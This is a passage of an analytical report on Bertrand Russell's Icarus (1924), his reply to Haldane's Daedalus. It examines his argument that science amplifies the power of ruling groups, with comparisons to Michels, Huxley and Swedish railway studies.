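# Bertrand Russell's Icarus and the argument that science amplifies the power of ruling groups

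## Haldane's lecture and Russell's reply

Bertrand Russell's *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) is a book of about sixty small pages on how science affects political and economic power. Russell, a British philosopher and logician, presented it as a reply to *Daedalus*, a forecast of the scientific future by the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane. He argued that science helps the people who direct states, large businesses, armaments, the press and education pursue their existing aims more effectively, but does not improve those aims. Science therefore does harm when the aims are bad. This report calls this the amplification argument.

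Both titles come from Greek legend. Daedalus, a craftsman and inventor, made wings for himself and his son Icarus. Daedalus flew to safety, but Icarus fell to his death. Russell feared that the populations to whom scientists had given new powers might meet the same fate as Icarus.

### What Haldane forecast

On 4 February 1923, Haldane, then a reader in biochemistry at Cambridge, gave a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a discussion club there. The London firm of Kegan Paul published a slightly expanded version that November as *Daedalus or Science and the Future*.

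The American edition of *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924) opens with Haldane's memory of a battle in 1915 in which the shell-bursts looked like the protagonists and the men like their servants. He then recalls three Europeans leaving a dance in India to look at a new star, and wonders whether the star was a world that its inhabitants had blown up by experiment. He thinks a universal protest might stop research before it led to such a disaster, but he does not expect one. He argues that capitalists will protect scientists because scientists make them money, and that competing nations will not give up the advantages of research. On this point he is close to Russell, since both assume that science has patrons with purposes of their own.

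Some of the forecasts that follow concern engineering. Haldane suggests that in four hundred years rows of windmills might power England, with the surplus energy stored as liquid hydrogen. He also thinks that within about 120 years chemists should be able to make a complete diet from materials such as coal and atmospheric nitrogen, which would make farming a luxury and move everyone into cities.

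Haldane's main subject is biology. He argues that every biological invention strikes people at first as a perversion and eventually becomes an unquestioned custom. Milking cows, for example, would disgust anyone who met it for the first time, yet it now seems natural. To show how the next inventions might follow the same course, he writes part of an essay by a rather dull Cambridge undergraduate 150 years in the future. The student reports that in 1940 a scientist bred an alga that fixes nitrogen from the air. It doubled wheat yields where nitrogen was scarce, ruined the purely agricultural countries, helped to cause unspecified disasters in 1943 and 1944, and turned the sea purple. In 1951 two researchers produced the first child by ectogenesis, the growth of an embryo outside the womb. By 1968 France was producing 60,000 children a year this way, and in the student's own England women bear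 fewer than 30 per cent of children. A small number of selected men and women supply the next generation, which the student says has brought gains in everything from first-class music to honesty.

Russell calls all this an "attractive picture" of science promoting human happiness. That description fits the cheap food and the conquest of disease, but not the book's ending, which tells readers that no beliefs, values or institutions are safe, and that the scientist of the future will grow conscious of a "ghastly mission" and be proud of it. Haldane himself allows that his dreams may be bad ones, and says the prospect is hopeful only if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers, which is close to Russell's own conclusion. *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, an essay in The New Atlantis, also objects to "attractive", and adds that Haldane need not have denied that science serves dominant groups.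 The two men differ more narrowly over whether applied science would make injustices so intolerable that people would end them, which Haldane expected and Russell saw little sign of.

### Russell in 1923

Russell was fifty-one when *Daedalus* appeared. He had made his name in logic and the foundations of mathematics before the First World War, and then spent much of the war opposing it. Trinity College, Cambridge, removed him from his lectureship in 1916. In 1918 a London magistrate sentenced him to six months in prison for an article suggesting that American troops might be used to intimidate strikers in Britain. In 1920 he travelled to Soviet Russia alongside a British Labour delegation. He was a socialist and had hoped for much from the revolution, but he came home a critic of Bolshevik rule. He spent most of the following year lecturing in Peking. He stood for Parliament as the Labour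 candidate in Chelsea in 1922 and again in December 1923, and lost both times.

Russell writes in *Icarus* that a "long experience of statesmen and government" has made him sceptical. His claim to that experience has some basis, partly because he grew up in the house of his grandfather, Lord John Russell, who had been prime minister.

In 1923 Russell and his wife, Dora, published *The Prospects of Industrial Civilization*, which treats industrialism and nationalism as the two great forces of the age. The Russells argue that machine production pushes capitalist and socialist societies alike towards large organizations, and that while the nation remains the largest of these, much of the new productive power goes into conflict between nations. They looked to socialism and some form of international authority for a remedy. The middle of *Icarus* makes much of the same argument far more briefly,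 which matters when judging how far Russell wrote it with Haldane in mind.

### From a lecture to a book

On 2 May 1923 Frank Galton of the Fabian Society, a socialist association that favoured gradual reform, wrote to Russell inviting him to lecture under the heading "Is Civilization Decaying?". The letter survives among Russell's papers at McMaster University in Canada (BRACERS, *Record Detail for 75031*, 2003). Haldane had read his paper to the Heretics three months earlier, so Russell could have heard about it, but *Daedalus* was not published for another six months.

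*Civilisation a Nuisance* (1923), an item in New Zealand's Shannon News, lists the speakers as Sidney Webb, Harold Laski, Russell, St. John Ervine, R. H. Tawney and Bernard Shaw. According to the paper, the first five would answer yes to the question, while Shaw would ask whether civilization was desirable at all. The item ran on 7 December and promised the lectures for "next month", but such news usually travelled from London by sea, so the series probably took place in the autumn. Russell's evening would then have fallen before *Daedalus* came out, or not long after. Either way, he had agreed to speak on the decay of civilization before he could have read Haldane in print.

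The contract is further evidence of this. Russell signed it with Kegan Paul on 27 December 1923, three weeks after his second defeat in Chelsea. BRACERS, *Record Detail for 123140* (2014), gives the title on the contract as "The Effect of Science on Social Institutions". Someone later wrote on the document that the book had come out as *Icarus*. The American magazine *The Survey* ran an article by Russell under the contract's title on 1 April 1924, the month in which E. P. Dutton issued the New York edition of the book.

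A few passages in *Icarus* help date its writing. Russell lists Spain among the countries that have shown how frail democracy is, and the obvious reason is General Primo de Rivera's seizure of power there in September 1923. He also refers to "the late Parliament" and to "the advent of a Labour Government". Britain voted on 6 December 1923 and the first Labour government took office on 22 January 1924, so he was probably still revising around the turn of the year, some weeks after *Daedalus* went on sale.

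*Icarus* does not answer *Daedalus* point by point. Russell names Haldane only in the introductory part and its one footnote, and the long central discussion of industry and organization would read the same if *Daedalus* had never existed. The fourth part does take up subjects that Haldane had just made fashionable, selective breeding and the control of character through the glands. Russell remarks there that men of science tend to imagine their reforms in the hands of people like themselves. He names nobody, but the remark fits Haldane's undergraduate, who never asks who chose the ancestors. Most likely, Russell had a lecture on science and institutions largely worked out, and he or his publisher saw that it would pair well with *Daedalus* and gave it a new opening and title. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and a comparison of the lecture with the book could overturn it.

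### The five parts, and what Russell leaves out

The book has four numbered parts and a conclusion. In the first part, "Introductory", Russell says that science has increased human control over nature, and that this would make people happier if they were rational, but they are "bundles of passions and instincts". He compares them to domestic dogs, which overeat because they inherit the appetite of wolves that had to struggle for food, and says that in people the dangerous appetite is for fighting.

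"Effects of the Physical Sciences" is a brief history of industrialism. People used the higher productivity of labour first to increase the population, then to live more comfortably, and finally to put more energy into war. "The Increase of Organization" is the longest part, at twenty pages in the American edition compared with eight for the history before it. Russell describes how railways, the telegraph and the mass press made it possible to control large numbers of people from a centre, and explains why he expects democracy to weaken even where its forms survive. He ends this part hoping that a world government, brought about by force and harsh at first, might in time become tolerable.

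"The Anthropological Sciences" is named after Russell's term for all studies of human beings, from physiology and psychology to economics and history. It covers birth control, eugenics, intelligence tests, advertising and the glands, often satirically, and in places it relies on the racial assumptions of its day. In the conclusion, Russell states the amplification argument explicitly, asks whether anyone could make rulers kinder, and ends by doubting whether world government would be worth having.

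Russell excludes two large subjects at the start. One is biology, because he knows little about it and Haldane has covered it "admirably". He does not keep to this entirely, since he mentions eugenics under biology in the first part, as a speculation he will not pursue, and then gives it several pages in the fourth. He also says that the biological sciences have so far had very little effect, and that medicine, which he counts among the anthropological sciences, has worked within fairly narrow limits. Haldane thought the progress of medicine had changed Western Europe almost as deeply as the industrial revolution had. He wrote that most people there had died in childhood four hundred years earlier, while in his own day they lived to forty-five on average. Haldane is more convincing here, and Russell partly concedes the point later, when he writes that medicine and sanitation have left only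 war, famine and birth control to check population growth.

Russell's other exclusion matters more. He says science can affect life by giving people more power to satisfy the desires they already have, or by changing their picture of the world and with it the beliefs they act on. He confines himself almost entirely to the first effect, which he says has so far been "far the more important", but he offers no evidence for that ranking. The second effect interested Haldane most, so the two books overlap little on this subject. The New Atlantis essay objects that the restriction makes Russell's case nearly circular, because if he looks only at how science serves existing desires, he is bound to find it serving existing rulers and to miss the ways it might create new ones.

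The objection has force, though less than it first seems to. Russell does discuss changes in who rules. He says that governments will tend to suit the men who control armaments and raw materials, and which raw materials mattered depended on science. But he never considers at length whether new knowledge might change what powerful people want, and he needs some answer to that before he can say that science leaves their purposes unchanged.

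### How readers received it

Russell was in the United States when the American edition came out. His wife wrote to him on 25 April 1924 about the sales of *Icarus* and a row he had got into at Harvard, according to BRACERS, *Record Detail for 118576* (2010). The book did well in the United States, where Dutton's edition (1924) went through seven printings between April 1924 and June 1925, compared with nine for *Daedalus*. The size of the printings is unknown, so the comparison is rough. In London, *Daedalus* had reached its eighth impression by March 1928 and *Icarus* its fourth.

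The two books began *To-Day and To-Morrow*, a series that Kegan Paul built on Haldane's success. According to an Oxford University Press blog essay, also titled *To-Day and To-Morrow*, the publisher had issued more than a hundred short books in the series by 1931. The essay describes *Icarus* as a "much gloomier warning" than the book it answered. *Daedalus* seems to have had the clearer influence on other writers. Winston Churchill read it and immediately wrote an essay titled "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", and Aldous Huxley used Haldane's idea of artificial wombs in *Brave New World*.

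Newspapers disagreed about how pessimistic *Icarus* was. Kegan Paul's advertisements quote the *Observer* as finding "utter pessimism" in it, while the Labour-supporting *Daily Herald* called it a stimulating book that left one "not at all discouraged". Publishers choose such quotes to sell copies, so they are weak evidence of what the reviewers thought.

A long review in London's Evening Standard, *Science. Blessing or Curse?*, is more informative. A New Zealand paper reprinted it in July 1924. The reviewer, who had written about *Daedalus* a few months earlier, found Russell's book "rather disjointed". He thought its prediction of a single world empire very improbable, because provinces with any memory of independence had recently revolted so successfully. Russell had said that big businesses, like football teams, care more about beating a rival than about the number of goals. The reviewer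 replied that such businesses would never agree to merge. This is a fair objection to union by consent, but Russell expected one side to conquer the other.

The reviewer agreed with Russell that liberty and democracy were declining, but he blamed the trade unions and drew a lesson Russell would have hated. He wrote that if a democratic government was too weak to put down strikes, the country would have to devise another form of government, even if that meant borrowing from Lenin. He also thought it significant that Italians had accepted Fascism so calmly as the lesser evil.

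## The argument and its premises

Russell never sets out the amplification argument in steps. He gives one piece of it in his introduction and most of the rest at the start of his conclusion, some fifty small pages later. The argument has four premises:

1. Science leaves people's desires as they are and increases their power to satisfy them. Russell writes that it may do so "without altering men's passions or their general outlook".
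2. The added power goes chiefly to people who already hold power. Science, he says, "enables the holders of power to realize their purposes more fully".
3. Those people's purposes are at present mostly bad, or in Russell's words "in the main evil".
4. Science supplies no better purposes. "Technical scientific knowledge does not make men sensible in their aims", he writes.

He concludes that "at present, science does harm by increasing the power of rulers".

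Russell calls a purpose evil if it leaves the world as a whole with less of what people agree is good. He judges purposes by their results, so a minister who sincerely believes he is serving his country can still have an evil purpose. Russell mostly has in mind the rivalry between nations.

The claim that science supplies no better purposes adds to the claim that it leaves desires alone by answering a further objection. Even if new knowledge does not change what rulers want at first, well-informed rulers might be expected to notice when their aims are foolish and drop them. Russell thinks this rarely happens. He says economics has had little effect on society, and where it seems to have had some, its recommendations matched what people already wanted. His explanation is that passion distorts judgment, so that people who feel an impulse to injure others persuade themselves that they will gain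 by it. He thinks intelligence would be enough to make the world almost a paradise if people acted rationally on the ends they deliberately choose. This is a claim about human psychology that evidence could count against, and it does not rely on the philosophical doctrine that facts can never tell us what to value.

Russell returned to the subject after the atomic bomb, in a review of Robert Jungk's *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*, a history of the atomic scientists. He wrote that the scientists had all adopted "the scientific faith that knowledge is good" without questioning it, and that their theoretical work then, rather suddenly, became important in power politics. McMaster University quotes the passage in an interview about Russell and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

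The argument's conclusion is only that science does harm in one way, by strengthening rulers. In his introduction Russell calls the changes due to science partly good and partly bad, and says he is unsure whether science will prove a blessing or a curse. The four premises don't show that science does more harm than good overall, because they don't weigh the harm done through rulers against benefits such as better health and greater comfort. In his last paragraph Russell goes further and warns that science threatens to destroy civilization. If that happened, the harm would outweigh the benefits, but the warning is a forecast about war, and someone could accept all four premises without believing it.

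### The words "at present"

Russell limits his conclusion to his own time and its institutions. He says he is describing dangers that exist "while we retain our present political and economic institutions", and when he judges that science does harm, he adds "at present" or "in the present age".

These limits matter because the same reasoning can show that science does good. If the holders of power wanted things that most people agree are good, and the other three premises stayed the same, science would help them bring those things about. Russell accepts that a gain in power is a gain for the world if the purposes behind it are good. He says that science makes kindly impulses more effective wherever they exist, and makes people "more cleverly diabolic" only where they are absent. He rejects the belief that scientific progress must be a boon whoever controls it, which he calls a comfortable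 delusion of the nineteenth century. A reader who thought better of the statesmen of 1924 could accept the rest of his argument and conclude that science was a blessing.

Russell's remarks about institutions leave unclear how much he blames science. He says that the growth of large organizations would not be very tragic if they did not stop at national frontiers, a fact "with which science has nothing to do". Shortly afterwards, he says that science and industrialism do harm because they have not been strong enough to produce an international organization. The political scientist Charles Rubin, in his 2005 essay in The New Atlantis, finds the place of science in this account ambiguous. The two passages are consistent if national rivalry supplies the aim and science the means. But science is then only one of two causes, and Russell gives no way to tell how much of the harm is due to each.

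### The dog and the wolf

Russell uses the behaviour of animals to explain why he expects harm when people keep the same desires but become better at satisfying them. He says that a species that survives for long in a stable environment reaches a balance between its passions and the conditions of its life. Dogs have lost that balance and overeat because they still have a wolf's hunger but now get food easily. Russell generalises that when some amount of a thing is useful and the thing becomes easier to get, instinct will usually lead an animal to take more than is useful.

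Russell says that the human instincts that have lost their balance are power and rivalry. A society that needs nearly all its labour to feed itself can spare little for fighting. Machines free labour, and by Russell's account national rivalry absorbs more and more of it. Science could therefore do harm even if nobody had become any worse. A modern statesman might be no more quarrelsome than a tribal chief and still do far more damage, because he has factories and railways.

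The comparison is weaker in other respects. A dog that overeats harms itself, while a ruler who fights too much may mainly harm other people and benefit himself. Russell would reply that the ruler is mistaken about his own interest, since he believes that what benefits one person in the long run mostly benefits others too. He supports this hopeful view with little more than a story about Quaker shopkeepers, who refused to bargain because they thought it a lie to ask more than they would accept, and who grew rich because customers found fixed prices convenient. A dog also has an owner who can take the bowl away. Russell says that people's instincts will have to be "artificially curbed", but no one is in a position to do this to the world's governments, which is one reason he goes on to discuss world government.

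Rubin uses the Quaker story against Russell. He asks why, if impulses that were once useful can become self-defeating, kindly impulses should not take their place. He argues that Russell has assumed, at best by analogy, that rivalry was what helped our ancestors survive. He also thinks life would be much worse than it is if the passions for injury, power and rivalry were as strong as Russell suggests.

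The last of these objections is the least troubling for Russell, because he is mainly concerned with how people behave in groups, and a man can be gentle at home and still support a war. The question about kindly impulses is harder to answer. The example of the dog shows that an appetite can outlast its usefulness, but not that human rivalry is such an appetite, or that it is stronger than the impulse to cooperate. Wolves also hunt in packs, so dogs have inherited cooperative impulses from them as well as hunger.

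### Absolute and relative power

When Russell says that science increases the power of rulers, he could mean their absolute power, which is how much they can do, or their relative power, which is their share compared with everyone else's. He does not distinguish between the two. The table shows the difference with invented figures, in which rulers start with 60 units of power and everyone else has 40.

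| Effect of the invention | Rulers | Everyone else | Rulers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invention | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Multiplies everyone's power by 5 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Multiplies rulers' power by 5 and others' by 2 | 300 | 80 | 79% |
| Multiplies rulers' power by 2 and others' by 5 | 120 | 200 | 38% |

If an invention multiplies everyone's power by five, the rulers' share stays at 60 per cent, but they can do far more harm than before. If it multiplies the rulers' power by five and other people's by two, the rulers' share rises to 79 per cent and they become harder to resist, even though everyone can do more. As the last row shows, an invention can double the rulers' power and still weaken their hold over everyone else.

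Russell's warnings about war depend only on the absolute amount of power governments have. Two governments that acquire the same new weapon may be no nearer to beating each other, but they can destroy more in the attempt. His main conclusion is that science does harm by increasing the power of rulers. This too can hold without their share of power growing, provided that other people's ability to protect themselves does not keep pace with the rulers' ability to hurt them. Russell plainly thought this was the case in war, which he describes as now directed mainly against civilians.

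Russell's claims about politics within a country depend on relative power. He says that groups have become "more docile to leaders", and that real democratic control tends to shrink even where formal democracy spreads. Neither claim would follow if the governed gained power as fast as their rulers. Russell therefore needs a reason to think that inventions favour rulers, and his reason is that modern communications help central control. An invention that spread power evenly would count against his claims about democracy but not against his fears about war.

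### Whether inventions change what people want

Rubin's charge of circularity bears on the first premise, because Russell leaves out the ways science changes people's picture of the world. Russell says he does this for lack of space, which is a fair reason. But at the end of the book he states that science has not given people more self-control or kindliness, having set aside much of the evidence that could show whether this is true. The exclusion does not always help his case. For example, he mentions that people drew arguments for nationalism from Darwin's theory of evolution, then drops the matter because it is the kind of effect he has decided not to consider. The exclusion also does not settle who gains power or what they do with it. Rubin suggests a better basis for Russell's view, that natural instinct will win out whatever philosophy people adopt. If so, the claim that science leaves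 desires alone depends on the comparison with the dog and is open to ordinary counterexamples.

Haldane gives several examples of science changing what people consider good. Once people understood hygiene, he says, resignation to an epidemic changed from a religious virtue into an offence that deserved punishment. As fewer people died young, religion put less stress on a good death and more on a good life. He argues that most virtues lie between two extremes, so actions that used to be good can become bad as human power grows. Patriotism, he says, was once "a flame upon the altar", and better armaments have turned it into a fire that devours the world.

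The example of patriotism supports Russell, since the feeling stayed the same while its effects became far worse. Hygiene is a better example for Haldane. Although people had presumably always wanted to avoid the plague, their view of what they ought to do about it changed. New knowledge can evidently change people's duties without changing their deepest desires, and Russell's account hardly allows for this.

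Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) study such changes more closely in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, which examines four cases in which they think technology contributed to a radical change in a society's morals. One is the end of duelling in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century. Gentlemen had fought duels to defend their honour, and the custom long survived moral arguments against it. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has argued that duelling lost its connection with honour partly because businessmen and tradesmen took it up. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols helped spread it to the middle class, though they treat technology as one cause among many.

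Another of their cases is the contraceptive pill. Philosophical Disquisitions (2023), a philosophy blog, explains how it could have changed sexual morality. Before effective contraception, sex between men and women nearly always carried a risk of pregnancy, and women bore most of the burden. Societies had strict rules of chastity, especially for women. Contraceptives that women could control removed much of the risk, and attitudes changed dramatically.

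It is uncertain how much of that change was due to the pill. The paper *Understanding value change* refers to its "alleged" effect on sexual morality. According to Europeana's online exhibition *The pill*, some historians think sexual attitudes changed rapidly in the 1960s, while others see a gradual shift from the end of the nineteenth century. If the gradual account is right, the pill at most sped up a change already under way. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) adds that the moral effects of a new technique depend partly on the concepts people bring to it, such as reproductive autonomy.

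Even a modest effect would be hard to reconcile with Russell's division between satisfying desires and changing beliefs, because the pill seems to have done both. It made an old desire less risky to satisfy, and people then changed their minds about whether satisfying it was wrong. Russell's first premise is too strong if it means that greater power never affects people's values.

Russell's argument needs only a weaker claim, that science has not made rulers less fond of power and rivalry, and none of these cases refutes it. The end of duelling comes closest, because a ruling class changed its own fighting habits. But that class stopped fighting over private insults without giving up war. Russell notes that until very recently Parliament had represented the class that supplied the army's officers.

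### Birth control and who gains from an invention

Rubin's point that science might create new dominant groups only slightly weakens the argument. If oil makes a new set of men powerful, and their purposes are as bad as those of the men they replaced, science still does harm in the way Russell describes. An invention that strengthened no dominant group, old or new, would be a more serious problem for the argument, and Russell describes one.

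Russell calls the spread of birth control "a victory of individual over collective passions", the opposite of what he sees in industrialism. He gives the example of France, where he says people collectively wanted a large population to defeat their enemies in war, but as parents wanted small families so that their children would inherit more and cost less to educate. The wish for small families prevailed, in many cases even over religious scruples.

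Birth control spread even though most governments opposed it. Russell attributes their opposition partly to superstition and the Catholic vote, and partly to a desire for large armies and for enough competition between workers to keep wages low. He says the police confiscated books on the subject if the people who needed them could understand them. Even so, he expected the population of most white nations to stop growing within fifty years. Birth control had given ordinary people a power their rulers did not want them to have, so the rulers' relative power had fallen, at least in this part of life.

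Russell does not explain why contraception worked against rulers, but what he says about industry suggests a reason. Railways and factories need expensive equipment, and so require large organizations with someone in charge. A couple can use contraception cheaply and without taking orders from anyone, and a government cannot easily tell whether they are using it. If this is right, science favours the holders of power mainly when an invention needs a lot of capital or many people working together.

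The example of birth control also limits his conclusion that science does harm at present. Russell thinks that a purely selfish man does less damage than one moved by "public spirit", and that the world needs a nearly stationary population to avoid war and famine. By his own standards, birth control was doing good under the institutions of 1924. He omits it from his closing summary, where he says that science has reduced the role of private passions, although he has just described how birth control increased their role.

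Rulers may also learn to use such an invention for their own ends. Russell predicts that governments will oppose the teaching of birth control among Africans, for fear of losing recruits to their armies, and that a world government might instead use it to make "subject races" less prolific. He treats a shrinking white share of the world's population as a danger in itself. Rubin takes the passage's casual racialism as a sign that such a government would be unlikely to treat people as political equals. Yet Russell was right that a state might want to limit births instead of encouraging them. Under its one-child policy, from about 1980 to 2015, China's government used contraception to hold down births, including among couples who wanted more children.

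## Central control and the growth of organization

Russell thought most inventions that had changed society by 1924, unlike contraception, strengthened people who already held power. Industry needed large organizations, and the telegraph and the railway let a few people control them from a distance.

### Orders by telegraph, troops by rail

Russell begins by arguing that an industry that needs expensive machinery also needs a large organization to pay for it and run it. Goods are cheaper to make in large quantities, so firms grow and then have to organize their selling on the same scale. He says many industries effectively become a single business in each nation.

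Even where a large organization was needed, Russell says, a central authority had great difficulty controlling anything far away before railways and telegraphs. The rulers of ancient empires, and of China until modern times, appointed provincial governors but had to let them decide almost everything. A ruler who disliked what a governor did could stop him only by fighting a civil war, which the ruler might lose. Ambassadors also had a good deal of freedom, because they often had to act before instructions could arrive from home. Businesses had the same difficulty and left much to their subordinates.

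The telegraph, the telephone and wireless removed the delay. Russell adds that railways and steamers made it easy to send troops if anyone disobeyed. A governor obeyed a telegram partly because he knew that soldiers could follow by train. *The train wrecks of modernization* (2025), a study of railways and separatist movements in Europe, describes how the Russian imperial government used its new line from St Petersburg to Warsaw in 1863 to send the troops that crushed a Polish revolt.

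However, the governor who loses his independence is himself a ruler. When power moves from a province to the capital, one ruler gains at another's expense, and a peasant may be no worse off under a distant minister than under a nearby governor. To show that ordinary people also lose, Russell needs to show that large organizations direct their lives more closely than before. He proposes a way to measure this.

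### Intensity of organization

Russell complains that people argued about organization as if the only choices were none or as much as possible. He compares this to a dispute about heating in which one party wants rooms at absolute zero and the other at the melting point of iron. He admits to "a temperamental leaning to anarchism", but he thinks an industrial world needs much more organization than it had in 1924. He attributes the trouble to the kind of organization and its purpose.

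Russell defines the intensity of organization for one person as the proportion of that person's acts that some group determines by its orders or advice. The group may act through a democratic vote or through its officials. A community's intensity of organization is the average for its members.

Russell's example is a railway worker or miner. His managers control almost everything he does at work, and his union decides whether he strikes. Party committees limit his choice at elections to two or three candidates, and the state decides what his children learn. He probably chooses his own wife, though only from his own class. Russell compares him with a craftsman or landowning peasant who cannot read and does not have his children educated.

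Russell gives no figures for the two men, so those in the table are invented. An ordinary week is treated as 100 acts, and the figures show how many of them a group determines.

| Part of life | Acts in a week | Determined by groups: railway worker | Determined by groups: peasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 60 | 54 | 5 |
| Home and children | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| News, politics and leisure | 20 | 7 | 2 |
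| Total | 100 | 66 | 8 |

The intensity of organization is 66 per cent for the railway worker and 8 per cent for the peasant. A community of 30 such workers and 70 such peasants averages about 25 per cent. If 50 of the peasants take jobs on the railway, the average rises to about 54 per cent, although neither way of life has changed. Russell notes that intensity also rises when an organization takes up more of its members' lives, as the state does in wartime. If wartime rules determined ten more of each railway worker's acts, the average would reach about 62 per cent.

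The measure counts every act equally, so choosing a wife matters no more than tightening a bolt. It also combines orders with advice, which people can ignore. More seriously, Russell leaves out the unconscious influence of groups, except where it leads to conscious influence. A peasant who would never work on a Sunday or marry outside his village may follow custom as closely as a railwayman follows a timetable, but much of that custom would not count. Some of the increase that Russell attributes to industrialism may therefore be a change from unspoken pressure to explicit instructions.

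Intensity also does not show who gives the instructions. A strike that union members freely vote for counts the same as a foreman's order, so a community could be highly organized and still govern itself.

### Who decides inside an organization

Russell wants to measure how far each organization is a democracy, an oligarchy (rule by a few) or a monarchy. He says no organization is purely one of these. All need executives, who can often decide policy even if the rules give them no right to. Where executives need the members' consent, they may control what the members hear so completely that they can always count on a majority.

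The shareholders of a railway company own it and can in theory overrule the directors, but Russell says they have no adequate way to organize an opposition. He calls the president of an American railroad "almost a monarch". He thinks political parties are moving in the same direction, as printed propaganda becomes more important. On a few questions that arouse strong popular feeling, he says, party leaders still have to follow their members.

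Russell says that this subject too needs numbers, but he does not explain how to calculate a degree of democracy. One way to connect it with intensity is to ask how many of the railway worker's 66 organized acts follow from decisions in which he had a real say. The answer might be ten if his union consults its members honestly, or none if its leaders settle everything beforehand and then manage the vote. The intensity is 66 per cent in both cases, but the leaders have much more power in the second.

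The sociologist Robert Michels had reached a similar conclusion in *Political Parties* (1911), which Russell does not mention in *Icarus*. Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions, especially in Germany. He argued that a few leaders had come to control these organizations despite their commitment to democracy, which suggested that other organizations would probably come under such control too. Thousands of members cannot meet to decide every question, so they leave the work to full-time officials. The officials become experts, control the funds and the party newspapers, and want to keep their positions, while most members are content to let them lead. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

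Michels's explanation is compatible with Russell's but depends much less on science. A party with enough members and paid officials could become an oligarchy even without telephones. If Michels is right, inventions matter mainly because they make organizations larger and bring more of life under their control, and the organizations then become oligarchies for internal reasons. Russell's claim is more cautious, since he describes a tendency with exceptions, while Michels claimed to have found a law.

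### Tolstoy, Huxley and popular revolt

The argument that inventions strengthen oppressors is older than *Icarus*. In about 1900 the novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote that where a small group uses its power to oppress everyone else, "every victory over Nature will inevitably serve only to increase that power". Huxley (1947) opens *Science, Liberty and Peace* with this passage and says that later events have followed the same course.

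Tolstoy's claim is stronger than Russell's. His words "every" and "inevitably" leave no room for exceptions such as contraception. Huxley is more careful, saying that no social evil has only one cause and that science is one of several causes of the decline of liberty in the twentieth century.

Huxley's most striking argument concerns weapons. During the European revolutions of 1848, a sporting gun was a match for a soldier's musket, and a barricade of overturned carts and paving stones gave enough protection against cavalry and cannon. A century later, he says, no weapon available to ordinary people could compete with tanks, bombers and flame-throwers. Better transport and communications had also made the police far more effective than Joseph Fouché's force under Napoleon. Huxley thinks people had previously owed much of their freedom to the inefficiency of their governments.

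The contrast with 1848 is too simple. Crowds with sporting guns were not very safe even then, since armies defeated most of that year's risings before the end of 1849. A government also needs soldiers willing to fire its modern weapons. In February 1917 much of the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds, and the tsar fell despite his superior weapons. Huxley is probably right about a fight between a crowd and a loyal army, but he says little about what keeps an army loyal.

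Central control can also help rebels once they seize it. *Information Networks and Collective Action* (García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim, 2022) quotes Leon Trotsky's account of how the revolutionary council in Petrograd seized the post and telegraph offices, the railway stations and the printing works. After that, nobody could send a telegram or leave the city without the council's permission. This supports Russell's view that modern communications strengthen whoever controls them, but it also means rulers can lose that advantage quickly.

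Huxley differs from Russell about the economic causes of centralization. Russell assumes that industry needs expensive machinery. Huxley argues that inventors could have worked on cheap, simple tools for individuals and small groups, but large firms had more money to offer. He says that a small class of landlords had concentrated wealth in its own hands before the industrial revolution, that this wealth paid for machines suited to mass production, and that the profits concentrated wealth further. If this is right, science has favoured large organizations because they paid for it, and not because of any natural tendency to do so. Huxley adds that rapid technical change strengthens the state, because it makes owners and workers insecure and both turn to the state for help.

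One remedy Huxley favours is decentralization. He thinks democracy works best where many citizens have enough land, tools and skill to support themselves without relying on capitalists or the government. Nationalizing industry would not achieve this, because state enterprises copy big business and workers still depend on a boss. Trade unions help workers against employers, but Huxley says they too become large and centralized, and members' control over their leaders is "remote and rather shadowy". But small workshops may give up the savings of large-scale production. A country that chose them might also produce fewer weapons than its rivals, which would matter a great deal in the world Russell describes.

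Huxley's other remedy is non-violent resistance, where better weapons count for less. He cites Gandhi's campaigns in South Africa and India, and the German resistance to the French in the Ruhr in 1923, which eventually broke down because the resisters had not prepared for it. He accepts that non-violence may fail against a completely ruthless opponent, but argues that people would then be no worse off materially than if they had submitted or fought and lost. Non-violent resisters put pressure on rulers largely by refusing to work and obey, so the method depends on rulers needing them. AI systems that could replace subordinates would weaken it.

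### School inspectors in Sweden

Russell and Huxley support their claims with examples, which don't show how much difference the inventions made. Swedish records allow a more exact test in the field of education. Russell complained that the state trained teachers to be as alike as machines and taught children everywhere on a uniform pattern.

Sweden set up a national system of compulsory schools in 1842 but left the parishes to run and pay for them. The national government wanted schools with permanent buildings, but many parishes preferred ambulatory schools, which had none and cost less. Local priests and the government also disagreed about what to teach, since the priests cared most about the Lutheran catechism and the government wanted more geography and history. In 1861 parliament decided to appoint national inspectors to promote the government's policy.

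*Railroads and Reform* (Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall, 2022) examined whether trains made these inspectors more effective. The researchers used official figures from 1868, when the railways reached only part of the country, for 170 church districts outside the three largest cities. They treated a district as connected if both it and the inspector's home district had a station. They assumed that an inspector could comfortably travel about 30 kilometres by horse and return the same day. Peter Wingren, an inspector who lived in Lund, could reach three of his six districts this way and two more by train. The sixth was 44 kilometres away and had no station.

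The share of children in permanent schools averaged 35 per cent across all districts. It was 14 to 18 percentage points higher in connected districts, depending on which other differences the researchers took into account. A station made little difference if the inspector had no station near his own home, and lines that were only planned also made little difference. These results suggest that railways raised the share by helping inspectors travel, rather than in some other way, such as making places richer. Connected districts also taught geography and history to more of their children, though this result is less certain.

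These findings closely fit Russell's account of the provincial governor. In 1868 the inspectors had little formal authority and relied mainly on reporting districts that performed badly, but they seem to have had a large effect where they could visit easily. The main weakness is that the figures cover only one year, so the researchers could not compare a district before and after its station opened.

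The results provide no evidence for Russell's view that rulers' purposes are mostly bad. Many people would think the government was right about permanent schools and the parishes were being stingy. Local people could also use new inventions against the inspectors. One station master's son remembered his father running to the telephone to warn the schools when the school inspector left the station.

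### Railways and protest

The same Swedish railways also helped people organize against those in power. Melander (2020), in *Transportation Technology, Individual Mobility and Social Mobilisation*, followed 2,277 municipalities from 1881 to 1910, as the network grew from about 6,000 to 14,000 kilometres. He studied temperance societies, churches outside the state church, trade unions and left-wing parties, all of which wanted to extend the vote. By 1910 they had about 700,000 members in a population of 5.5 million.

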